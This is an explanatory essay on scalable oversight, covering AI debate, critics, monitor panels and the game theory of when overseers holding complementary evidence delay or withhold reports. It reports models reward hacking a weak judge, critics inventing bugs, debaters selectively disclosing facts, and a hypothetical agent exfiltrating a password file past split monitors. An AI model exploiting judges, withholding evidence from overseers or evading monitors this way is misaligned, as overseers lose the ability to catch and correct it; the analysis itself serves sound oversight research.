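# Complementary evidence and the incentive to withhold it in AI debate and multi-overseer schemes

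## AI debate, critics and panels of overseers: who holds the evidence and how they are paid

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. Several proposed methods have AI systems present evidence to a judge, which is a person or a weaker model that uses the evidence to form a belief or give a verdict. When no single system holds all the evidence, the rule that rewards the systems can give one of them an incentive to present its evidence late, present only part of it, or withhold it entirely.

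Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers and assigns two other models to monitor it. One monitor reads the file logs, which show the agent opening a file of customer passwords, as the maintenance work requires about once a week. The other reads the network logs, which show the agent uploading an encrypted archive to an outside storage service, as it does every night for backups. Anyone who had both logs would notice that the archive matches the password file in size and was sent four seconds after the agent opened that file. The two logs are complementary evidence, meaning that each is worth more once the judge knows the other. But each monitor sees only an event that looks routine, and has to decide whether it is worth reporting to the judge.

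### Why the judge needs evidence from stronger systems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why it is impractical for the judge to read everything itself. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and people cannot assess that much text fast enough to steer training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, which makes the judge weaker than the system it grades.

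In the experiment behind the post, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, whose weights stayed fixed, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. With further training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, a behavior called reward hacking. Such a judge needs someone to point out the flaws it misses, and the most likely candidates are systems about as capable as the one under review.

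### Debate, critics and panels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018), the original proposal, describes a game in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Both debaters receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears this one line of dispute rather than the full list of considerations about beaches and temperatures, and the debaters follow it until neither expects to change the judge's mind again. The game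 is used for training, and a trained system can give its opening answer without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Training could settle at an equilibrium but may never reach one. Irving and colleagues also prove that, with optimal play, a judge who can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Without a debate, the same judge checking single answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. They treat this as an analogy,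 since they do not expect practical machine learning to cover all of PSPACE.

A critic is rewarded for pointing out flaws in another system's output and, unlike a debater, need not defend an answer of its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics to comment on code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, the models' critiques were preferred to human critiques in 63% of comparisons. The critics also invented bugs, which could lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. A person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

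A panel collects reports from several overseers, meaning any people or systems that report on whether an AI's output or conduct is acceptable. The two monitors are the smallest possible panel. Irving and colleagues had already suggested using a majority vote of several judges to counter human bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of three to seven judges on debates about scientific and technological developments. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel rule significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. When similar judges discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the right answers had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. The judges on each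 panel read the same debate, whereas the two monitors read different logs.

### Four ways of paying

A verdict reward depends only on the judge's final belief or decision, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model called Alice proposes a solution, a critic called Bob attacks it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Much of the scheme's appeal is that nobody needs to know the true answer to run it. However, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that different sets of true statements can support the same correct verdict, so debaters can still choose which ones to disclose and in what order. The debater prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) explicitly instructs each debater to prioritise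 sources that strongly support its own side.

Pay per improvement rewards a report by how much it improves the judge's belief, given what others said before it. This requires a measure of how good a belief is, usually the log scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out true. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecaster who puts 0.8 on an event scores log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 if it happens and log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 if it doesn't. The highest possible score is zero, for a perfect forecast.

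The rule makes honest forecasts optimal. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is

p · log₂ q + (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − q).

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is zero only where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. The curve bends downward everywhere, so that point is the maximum. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 scores an average of −0.72 bits by reporting 0.8, −0.92 by reporting 0.95, and −0.85 by reporting 0.6.

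Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored human judges this way and subtracted 0.05 for every extra round of debate. Another round was worth having only if the judge expected to gain more than 0.05 bits from it, roughly what a rise from 0.80 to 0.83 on the true answer brings. That expected gain is the value of evidence. The debaters in the same study earned the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their own answer, true or not, which is a verdict reward with a logarithm inside it. (The two debaters' scores do not add up to a constant, but any shift in the judge's belief that helps one of them hurts the other.)

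Under pay per improvement, a report that moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.8 on a claim earns log₂ (0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits if the claim is true and loses 1.32 bits if it is false. The payments always total the improvement from the judge's first belief to the last, however many participants contributed. An overseer with a single chance to report does best by reporting honestly, for the reason just given, but the proof does not cover an overseer who can choose when to speak. In AI training, *MADA-RL* (2026) comes close to this form of pay. Its critic's learning signal compares the critic's correctness with the average accuracy of the models that answered first, so a right answer counts for most where those models failed. Market making, a 2020 oversight proposal by Evan Hubinger, also rewards a system for shifting a running forecast.

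An overseer can instead be rewarded for agreeing with the other overseers. Like a verdict reward, this needs no answer key, but it works badly for the two monitors. The file monitor has seen a routine event, and if the network monitor is expected to report nothing, the file monitor does best by reporting nothing too. The same holds for the network monitor, so silence on both sides is an equilibrium whatever the logs contain. This follows from the definition of the reward, but how often trained models would settle there is an empirical question. Carro and colleagues varied the make-up of their panels and the way judgments were combined, but not the reward. Their results for outnumbered judges do show that a correct minority can give way in discussion.

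A shared team reward gives every participant the same amount, for instance the judge's final log score. If the judge weighs evidence correctly, a monitor cannot expect to gain by hiding its log, since more information never lowers such a judge's expected score. But participants have trouble learning from a shared reward, because it is hard to tell from a single team-wide number what each member contributed. *Critique-RL* (2025) found a similar problem when it rewarded a critic only through the correctness of another model's output. Training failed to produce a good critic, because learning to give helpful feedback conflicted with learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* therefore added an earlier training stage that rewards the critic directly for telling them apart. Like pay per improvement, a team reward based on the judge's accuracy also requires someone to find out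 the truth eventually, which is a real drawback on the tasks where oversight matters most.

### How well debate works in 2025 and 2026

Debate has produced one encouraging result as a training method on a hard task. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, adding the critic raised peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it declined without the critic. To get these results, they had to limit critiques to at most 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length.

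Without training, the benefit of a critic depends on how critic and judge are paired. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five debater models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's labels in three of the pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that averages how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

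Human judges gain more consistently from debate than model judges do. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single expert arguing for one answer brought no improvement. The starting accuracy was below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Even with debate, the judges still made many errors in choosing between two statements. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. On contested factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports accuracy of 70.1% for human judges and 78.5% for model judges given human-like personas.

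Rivalry may not be the best arrangement when the systems are already cooperative. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models to look for the truth together and let each adopt the other's answer. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level questions, against 49.2% after a standard debate. This method applies the team idea through instructions alone, without rewarding the models for cooperating. The researchers assume that the models follow the instructions, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten either method.

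### What the debaters know

Nearly all of this evidence comes from set-ups where both debaters know the same things. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, both debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when the debaters chose them and the dishonest debater had to commit to its claim in advance. Michael and colleagues let both debaters read a whole short story and showed the judge only their arguments and selected quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same set-up with model debaters, and accuracy rose from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024)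 also gives the full story only to the debaters.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave both debaters the article on reading tasks. On their other tasks, everyone, including the judge, had all the material, and debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone. Elasky and colleagues gave the proposer and the critic the same context, and their judge also saw the problem and the answer. In the 2026 training experiment, the critic read the question and Alice's visible solution and lacked only her private reasoning.

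When debaters share the evidence, one who leaves out a damaging passage faces an opponent who has read it and can quote it. Nobody else has the file monitor's log, so no opponent can do the same to it. High accuracy with shared evidence is therefore weak grounds for confidence when the evidence is split. Most of the formal theory, like most of the experiments, assumes shared evidence. In the model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), both debaters observe the whole state of the world before they answer. Kovařík and Carey mention a possible extension in which each debater observes it only imperfectly, which they consider particularly relevant to questions about human preferences, such as where to eat.

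## How to tell whether two pieces of evidence are complements or substitutes

Splitting the evidence between overseers does not always do harm. If both monitors had seen the same suspicious login, the judge would need only one of their reports. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate the difference between substitutes and complements with a commuter who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Checking a barometer and looking at the clouds are substitutes, because either observation makes the other less useful. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which the air becomes saturated) are complements, because neither is a good guide to rain by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

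### The value of a piece of evidence

Suppose a judge has to make a decision d, and the payoff u(d, Y) depends on an unknown fact Y, such as whether an AI agent stole a password file. The judge first learns a piece of evidence A, which economists call a signal, and then picks the decision with the highest expected payoff. Averaged over everything A might turn out to be, the judge's payoff is

V(A) = Σₐ P(A = a) · max_d E[u(d, Y) | A = a].

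Write V(∅) for the expected payoff of a judge with no evidence. The value of A is V(A) − V(∅), and the value of B to a judge who already knows A is V(A, B) − V(A). Neither can be negative, because the judge can always ignore what it learns. The two pieces are

- substitutes if V(A, B) − V(A) ≤ V(B) − V(∅), so that B is worth less once the judge knows A;
- complements if V(A, B) − V(A) ≥ V(B) − V(∅), so that B is worth more once the judge knows A.

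Both inequalities compare V(A, B) + V(∅) with V(A) + V(B), which treats A and B alike. If A makes B more valuable, B therefore makes A more valuable by the same amount. With more than two signals, the value of adding each one must fall as the judge gets more of the others for the signals to be substitutes, and rise for them to be complements.

The definitions cover forecasts as well as verdicts. Chen and Waggoner prove that every decision problem is equivalent to some scoring rule that makes honest forecasts optimal. The judge reports a belief, and the score is the utility that the best decision for that belief would have produced.

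Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, proposed a stricter definition, under which two signals are complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every possible decision problem. They characterise such pairs by comparing two auxiliary signals in Blackwell's sense, where one signal ranks above another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it. Chen and Waggoner build on this work but define complements and substitutes relative to a particular decision, because most pairs of signals can be either. Temperature and dew point may be complements for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella and substitutes for someone choosing how warmly to dress. The share prices of two technology companies are substitutes for an investor considering the whole sector, but complements for one choosing between them.

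V assumes that the judge uses the evidence perfectly, so it is an upper limit for a real judge. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that, under the log rule and similar rules, a person's actual gain from an AI's advice equals the value the advice adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for misusing it. They also model people who treat the advice as independent of their own information even when both rest on the same facts. These people count the shared facts twice, so informative advice can leave them worse off than no advice.

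*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates a similar upper limit and reports that people improved more when the AI model had more information that they lacked. The paper calls this information "human-complementary", but the term means only that the information adds something to what the person knows, which substitutes can also do.

### Three cases under the log rule

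Under the log scoring rule, the value of evidence is the amount of uncertainty it removes. A judge who puts probability p on an event expects to score −H(p), where

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

is the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the judge is certain.

Suppose a breach requires both A, that the agent obtained a password, and B, that someone left a network port open. A and B are independent, and each has probability 1/2. The probability of a breach is therefore 1/4, so the judge starts with 0.811 bits of uncertainty about whether one occurred. If the judge learns that A is false, no uncertainty remains. If the judge learns that A is true, the breach depends only on B, and 1 bit remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so learning A alone is worth 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Learning B first would also leave 0.5 bits on average, and learning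 A would then remove all of it. A is worth more after B (0.5 bits) than alone, so the two facts are complements.

The extreme case of complements is exclusive-or, where Y is true if exactly one of A and B is true. Suppose an agent may have flipped a safety switch once in the morning and once in the afternoon, each with an even chance, and the judge wants to know whether the switch ended up in the wrong position, which happens if the agent flipped it exactly once. The morning record alone leaves the judge at 50%, so it is worth 0 bits. Once the judge has seen the afternoon record, the morning record is worth 1 bit, because it settles the question.

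Two detectors that examine the same event can be substitutes. Suppose the event has an even chance of occurring, each detector is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first reading reduces the judge's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, a reduction of 0.278 bits. The second reading agrees with the first 68% of the time, which raises the judge's confidence from 80% to 94%. The rest of the time it contradicts the first and returns the judge to 50%. On average, 0.540 bits of uncertainty remain, so the second reading removes another 0.182 bits. The second reading still helps, but it removes less uncertainty than it would have alone, so the two readings are substitutes.

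The file log and the network log from the server example are closest to exclusive-or. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent stole the file, and the sizes in each log follow the same distribution whether or not it did. Either log alone then leaves the judge at 1%. If a theft always produces an archive of matching size, and an innocent backup matches by coincidence one time in a thousand, a match between the logs raises the probability of theft to 91%.

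### What independence implies

In all three cases, the label follows from how the two pieces of evidence depend on each other. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Under the log rule, the value of A is I(A; Y). To a judge who already knows B, it is I(A; Y | B), the same quantity calculated with B known. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves that revealing A after B also earns this amount on average under pay per improvement.

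The total information that A gives about B and Y together does not depend on which of them comes first, so I(A; B) + I(A; Y | B) = I(A; Y) + I(A; B | Y). Rearranged, this is

I(A; Y | B) − I(A; Y) = I(A; B | Y) − I(A; B).

The left side is how much more A is worth once the judge knows B. The two results take a line each:

- If A and B are independent, I(A; B) = 0, so the change is I(A; B | Y) ≥ 0 and they are complements.
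- If A and B are independent given Y, I(A; B | Y) = 0, so the change is −I(A; B) ≤ 0 and they are substitutes.

The detectors' readings are independent given the truth. They agree more often than chance would allow only because both track the same event, so the second reading partly repeats what the judge learned from the first. This overlap is 0.096 bits, the drop from 0.278 to 0.182. In the breach case, the password and the port are independent at first. But once the judge knows that no breach occurred, the judge can infer from the agent having the password that the port was closed. This dependence is 0.189 bits, the rise from 0.311 to 0.5.

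Kong and Schoenebeck use "complements" and "substitutes" as names for these two independence conditions. Under the log rule, the conditions guarantee the corresponding labels, but many pairs satisfy neither condition. By the equation, the pieces in such a pair are complements if they depend on each other more strongly when the truth is held fixed than when it isn't.

### Evidence that an overseer can divide

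A monitor doesn't have to share its whole log, and two logs that are substitutes when shared in full may contain parts that are not. Chen and Waggoner therefore define weak, moderate and strong versions of both substitutes and complements. The weak version considers only whole signals. The moderate version also considers coarsened signals, in which several readings lead to the same report, as when someone announces a die roll only as "small" or "large". The strong version adds randomised signals, such as a barometer reading that is wrong with a fixed probability.

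Let A′ be any version of A that the definition allows. Moderate and strong substitutes must satisfy

V(A′, B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A, B) − V(A),

which means that revealing more of A never makes B more valuable. For complements, the inequality is reversed. Strong substitutes are always moderate substitutes, and moderate substitutes are always weak ones. The strong version matters most for strategic overseers, because any reporting strategy, however devious, amounts to a randomised function of what the overseer knows.

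Chen and Waggoner illustrate the difference with signals that mix both kinds of evidence. In a monitoring version of their example, both logs show whether the agent logged in at night, and each also shows whether one of two possible flips of the safety switch happened. The judge earns 1.1 points for correctly guessing whether there was a night login and 1 point for correctly guessing whether the switch is in the wrong position. Each is equally likely to be true or false. Either log alone reveals whether there was a night login, which raises the judge's expected score by 0.55 points. Adding the other log reveals the switch's position and raises the expected score by another 0.5. Taken whole, the logs are weak substitutes, because the second adds less than the first. If the login were worth 1 point and the switch 1.1, the first log would add 0.5 and the second 0.55, making the logs weak complements.

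The first monitor can change the value of the second log by choosing which parts of its own log to disclose. Under the original points, if it reveals only the login, the second log is worth nothing, because half of the switch record is useless. If it then adds its own half of the switch record, the second log is worth 0.5. If it starts with its half of the switch record instead, the second log is worth 1.05, and revealing the login as well cuts this to 0.5. The logs are therefore neither moderate substitutes nor moderate complements. A label based on whole logs depends here on a tenth of a point, which is much smaller than the changes the first monitor can cause.

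Under the log rule, the two independence results hold even in the strong version. The password and the port are strong complements, and so are the two halves of the switch record. The two detectors are strong substitutes.

### The same evidence under different rules

Two pieces of evidence can be complements for one decision and substitutes for another. In the breach case, A and B are complements under the log rule. Suppose that instead of making a forecast, the judge either clears the agent or leaves the case open. Clearing the agent gains 0.25 if there was no breach and loses 0.75 if there was one, while leaving the case open gains nothing. With a 1/4 chance of a breach, the two options are equally good. If the judge learns A first, it is false half the time, and the judge then clears the agent and gains 0.25, so A is worth 1/8. Learning B after that helps only when A is true and B is false,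 which happens a quarter of the time, so B is worth 1/16. A and B are therefore substitutes for this decision. The example is a counterexample of Chen and Waggoner's, restated as a decision.

Now suppose the judge has to decide whether to shut the agent down, which gains 1 if there was a breach and loses 1 if there wasn't. Learning that A is true raises the probability of a breach only to 1/2, where a shutdown gains nothing on average. Learning A alone is therefore worth 0, and learning B after A is worth 1/4. The two facts are substitutes for clearing the agent, because one missing element is enough, and complements for shutting it down, because that requires both.

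Exclusive-or evidence doesn't change in this way. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calculates that, under squared error, the pieces are again worth nothing separately and 1/4 together. Anunrojwong (2018), in *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes*, proves that variants of exclusive-or are the only signals that are weak complements for every decision problem, so no scoring rule can make them behave as true substitutes. There is no useful equivalent for substitutes, since Chen and Waggoner show that signals can be moderate substitutes for every decision problem only in the trivial case where any one of them gives the judge as much information as all of them together.

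### Rare misconduct

The choice of scoring rule matters especially when the judge is looking for something rare. In *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021) consider an event with a 2% base rate and a series of reports that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They use the quadratic rule, which scores a forecast as twice the probability it put on the true outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. The third report raises the average score the most. The table gives the average gain from each report under this rule and under the log rule, and the judge's belief if every report so far has been positive.

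| Report | Belief if all reports are positive | Gain, quadratic rule | Gain, log rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5% | 0.0017 | 0.0234 |
| Second | 24.6% | 0.0041 | 0.0221 |
| Third | 56.6% | 0.0062 | 0.0194 |
| Fourth | 83.9% | 0.0051 | 0.0157 |

The reports are independent given the truth, so under the log rule they are substitutes at any base rate, and each additional report is worth less than the one before. Under the quadratic rule, the expected gain from a report is twice the average squared change in the judge's probability. A first positive report raises that probability by only 5.5 percentage points, from 2% to 7.5%, because most positive reports about such a rare event are false alarms. A third positive report in a row raises it by 32 points. The log rule gives much more weight to changes near zero, such as the first one, which nearly quadruples the probability.

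Under the quadratic rule, the base rate therefore affects whether two reports are complements or substitutes. When the event has an even chance, the first of two 80%-reliable reports is worth 0.18 and the second 0.085. When one outcome has a 10% chance, a case Chen and Waggoner use, the first is worth 0.030 and the second 0.038. Factors other than rarity can also make evidence complementary. Anunrojwong finds that readings with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) errors can be complements in a wide range of standard decision problems.

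The effect is even stronger when a decision depends on a threshold. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. One positive finding puts the probability of disease at 6.5%, and two put it at 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, neither finding has any value without the other, even though they are independent given the truth. Similarly, with the 2% base rate, if a company investigates an agent only when the probability of misconduct exceeds 50%, two reports are never enough to trigger an investigation, but a third can be.

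This makes it easy to underrate overseers of rare misconduct. Amin and colleagues warn that how well an AI system performs alone can be a misleading guide to how much it helps someone who has other information. A developer who tested each monitor separately and counted only the investigations it triggered would conclude that all of them were useless.

The scoring rule also affects what the monitors earn. Under pay per improvement with the quadratic rule, the third report earns almost four times as much as the first on average, so an overseer who expects to be first has a reason to wait, as Schoenebeck and colleagues point out. The logarithmic rule removes that reason when the reports are independent given the truth, but not when the evidence lies in whether two logs match. Its payments can also differ greatly from a report's effect on decisions. A company that paid by the logarithmic rule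 and investigated only when the probability was above 50% would pay the most, on average, for a first report that could never start an investigation by itself.

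## Why pay per improvement makes holders of complementary evidence wait

Pay per improvement comes from prediction markets, in which people bet on an event and the market price serves as a forecast. In an ordinary market every bet needs someone on the other side, and a rational trader may refuse a bet because the offer suggests that the other party knows something. The economist Robin Hanson avoided this problem with the market scoring rule, in which a sponsor pays for the information. As Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, the sponsor's money gives even a lone trader a reason to reveal what they know. But a trader who can trade several times can still choose when to reveal it.

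### How the market scoring rule works

The sponsor posts a starting forecast, normally the probability that everyone would give before seeing any private evidence. The reporters then take turns either replacing the current forecast or leaving it alone. Once the truth is known, each reporter receives the score of every forecast they posted and pays the score of every forecast they replaced.

A breach requires both a stolen password and an open port, each with an even chance, and the forecast starts at 25%. Alice learns that the agent obtained the password and raises the forecast to 50%. Bob then reports that the port was open and raises it to 100%. Under the log rule, Alice earns log₂ (0.5/0.25) = 1 bit and Bob earns log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit. If Bob had found the port closed, he would have lowered the forecast to zero and still earned 1 bit, but Alice would have lost 0.585 bits. Her report was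 honest and accurate in both cases, but in the second it moved the forecast away from the actual outcome. She gains 0.208 bits on average over the two cases.

Alice's forecast cancels out of the total because Bob pays exactly what she receives for it. The sponsor spends 2 bits if the breach occurred and 0.415 bits if it didn't, regardless of the forecasts made along the way. The sponsor's expense is also capped, and for a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the cap is 1 bit.

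On their final turn, reporters have no later payment to protect, so they do best by reporting honestly. If everyone can also infer the evidence behind each report, the last forecast reflects all of the evidence, and the sponsor pays, on average, the value of that evidence taken together, which is 0.811 bits in the breach case. The timing of the reports changes only how the reporters divide this total.

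### The Alice–Bob–Alice game

In the smallest game where timing matters, Alice takes a turn, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice knows about the password and Bob knows about the port. Bob has only one turn, so he reports honestly. Alice can report before him, or leave the forecast unchanged and report after him.

Suppose Alice reports first. If the agent has the password, she raises the forecast to 50% and expects to gain 0.208 bits. If it doesn't, a breach is impossible, so she lowers the forecast to zero and earns log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. She earns 0.311 bits on average, which leaves 0.5 bits for Bob.

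If Alice waits, half the time Bob finds the port closed, lowers the forecast to zero and leaves her nothing to add. The other half, he raises the forecast to 50%, and she can then settle the question and earn one bit. She averages 0.5 bits to Bob's 0.311, so her share of the sponsor's money rises from 38% to 62%. Waiting is better for her whichever fact she holds, since she expects 0.5 bits either way, against 0.208 or 0.415 for speaking first.

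With the two detectors that are each right 80% of the time, Alice should instead report first. She expects 0.278 bits if she does but only 0.182 if she waits, because her reading partly repeats Bob's. If she and Bob had the very same reading, whoever reported first would get all the money.

The table gives the average pay, in bits, for each of the four examples. In the last two, reporters are assumed to hand over their records along with their forecasts.

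| Evidence | First to report | Second to report | Total | Alice's best timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password and open port | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.811 | After Bob |
| Two 80% detectors | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.460 | Before Bob |
| File log and network log | 0 | 0.076 | 0.076 | After Bob |
| Two halves of the switch record | 0 | 1 | 1 | After Bob |

Alice might also consider reporting part of her evidence early and the rest late. Kong and Schoenebeck show that she cannot gain from this when her evidence and Bob's are independent. Suppose she first reveals A′, some coarsened or randomised version of her evidence A, and then reveals everything after Bob has disclosed B. Her expected pay is

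I(A′; Y) + I(A; Y | B, A′).

Because A′ and B are independent, A′ would be worth at least as much after Bob's report, so the first term is at most I(A′; Y | B). Replacing the first term with this bound makes the sum I(A; Y | B), which is what Alice earns by saving everything for her last turn. A similar argument with the inequality reversed shows that Alice should reveal everything at once if her evidence and Bob's are independent given the truth. With other kinds of evidence, a partial report can earn her more.

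Alice's delay leaves the final forecast unchanged, but it hurts a judge who has to act before that forecast is ready. For example, a company that could still cut off an upload needs the monitors' evidence before the upload finishes.

### The rush and delay theorems

Chen and Waggoner extend these results to any number of reporters, any fixed order of turns, and any scoring rule under which only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score. They say that everyone rushes if each reporter makes an honest report before the next newcomer's first turn. They say that everyone delays if each reporter reveals nothing until after the last turn of the reporter who finishes just before them.

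Two of the theorems describe equilibria, and the other two are converses:

- If the evidence consists of strict, strong substitutes, everyone rushes in every equilibrium.
- If the evidence does not consist of strong substitutes, some order of turns has no equilibrium in which everyone rushes.
- If the evidence consists of strict, strong complements, everyone delays in every equilibrium.
- If the evidence does not consist of strong complements, some group of reporters and order of turns has no equilibrium in which everyone delays.

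"Strict" means that revealing more evidence changes the value of the other evidence. Without "strict", the value may also stay the same. Except in the rush theorem, "equilibrium" means perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every reporter's plan remains the best one after any sequence of reports, including unexpected ones, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. This excludes equilibria that depend on threats a reporter would not carry out.

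The delay proof works backwards from the end. In the Alice–Bob–Alice game, Alice reports honestly on the third turn because she has no further turns, and Bob does so on the second for the same reason. That leaves only the first turn to analyse. If Alice reveals A′ on the first turn and the rest on the third, she expects

V(A′) − V(∅) + V(A, B) − V(A′, B).

If she reveals nothing until the third turn, she expects V(A, B) − V(B). Waiting is better when

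V(A′, B) − V(B) > V(A′) − V(∅),

which holds when A′ is worth more to a judge who already knows B. Strict, strong complements satisfy this for every informative A′, so Alice cannot gain from revealing any part of her evidence before Bob speaks.

Adding a fourth turn, taken by Bob, reverses their positions. Bob will be honest on the fourth turn and Alice on the third. On the second turn, Bob knows that Alice will disclose everything before he speaks again, so he waits. On the first turn, Alice gains nothing by waiting, because Bob will stay silent until after her last turn. She earns the same amount whichever turn she reports on. In the breach example, she earns 0.311 bits and Bob earns 0.5. The same reasoning applies to longer games if we treat everyone who speaks between a reporter's two turns as Bob.

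The advantage of a late final turn can grow with the number of reporters. Suppose a breach requires three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, and Alice, Bob and Carol each know about a different one. They speak in that order twice. Alice has the earliest final turn and earns 0.138 bits from it on average, while Bob earns 0.156 from his and Carol earns 0.250 from hers.

The rush proof is simpler because Alice does not need to predict anyone's reaction. When pieces of evidence are substitutes, she earns more by reporting everything at once and then staying silent than by holding something back, whatever the others do later. But when she delays, she relies on Bob to speak honestly in the meantime, so the delay theorem requires the stricter kind of equilibrium.

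Both converses rely on Alice and Bob dividing a fixed sum, so Alice wants to leave Bob as little as possible. If the pieces of evidence are not strong substitutes, some partial report leaves Bob less than a full report would, so Alice prefers it to rushing. If they are not strong complements, some early report leaves Bob less than silence would, so she prefers it to waiting. The converses show only that rushing or waiting can fail to be Alice's best choice in the Alice–Bob–Alice order, not that such evidence always comes out late or always early.

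Changing the scoring rule can turn an incentive to wait into an incentive to report first. When two detectors, Alice and Bob, report on rare misconduct, Alice may do better to let Bob report first under the quadratic rule, but under the log rule she would rush to report before him.

Chen and Waggoner describe how the same incentives arise outside prediction markets. In a machine-learning contest designed by Abernethy and Frongillo, participants take turns updating a shared model, and each earns the amount by which their update reduces the model's error on test data. In a model of question-and-answer forums by Jain and colleagues, each participant posts only one answer but chooses when to post it. In one version, the asker sets a random threshold, and the prize goes to the answer that raises the value of the collected information past it. A participant's chance of winning is therefore proportional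 to the improvement their answer brings. If the answers are complements, everyone does best by posting as late as possible. A judge who credited whichever report finally tipped the decision would give monitors much the same incentive to wait.

### Earlier results for independent evidence

The 2010 paper by Chen and colleagues had already covered the case in which the evidence is independent given the truth. They illustrate it with customers who each bought a product from the same batch. A product has a 1% chance of breaking within a month if the manufacturer used good materials, and a 10% chance if it used poor ones. Each customer knows only whether their own product broke. Chen and colleagues prove that immediate honesty is the only equilibrium here, whether the number of turns is finite or infinite.

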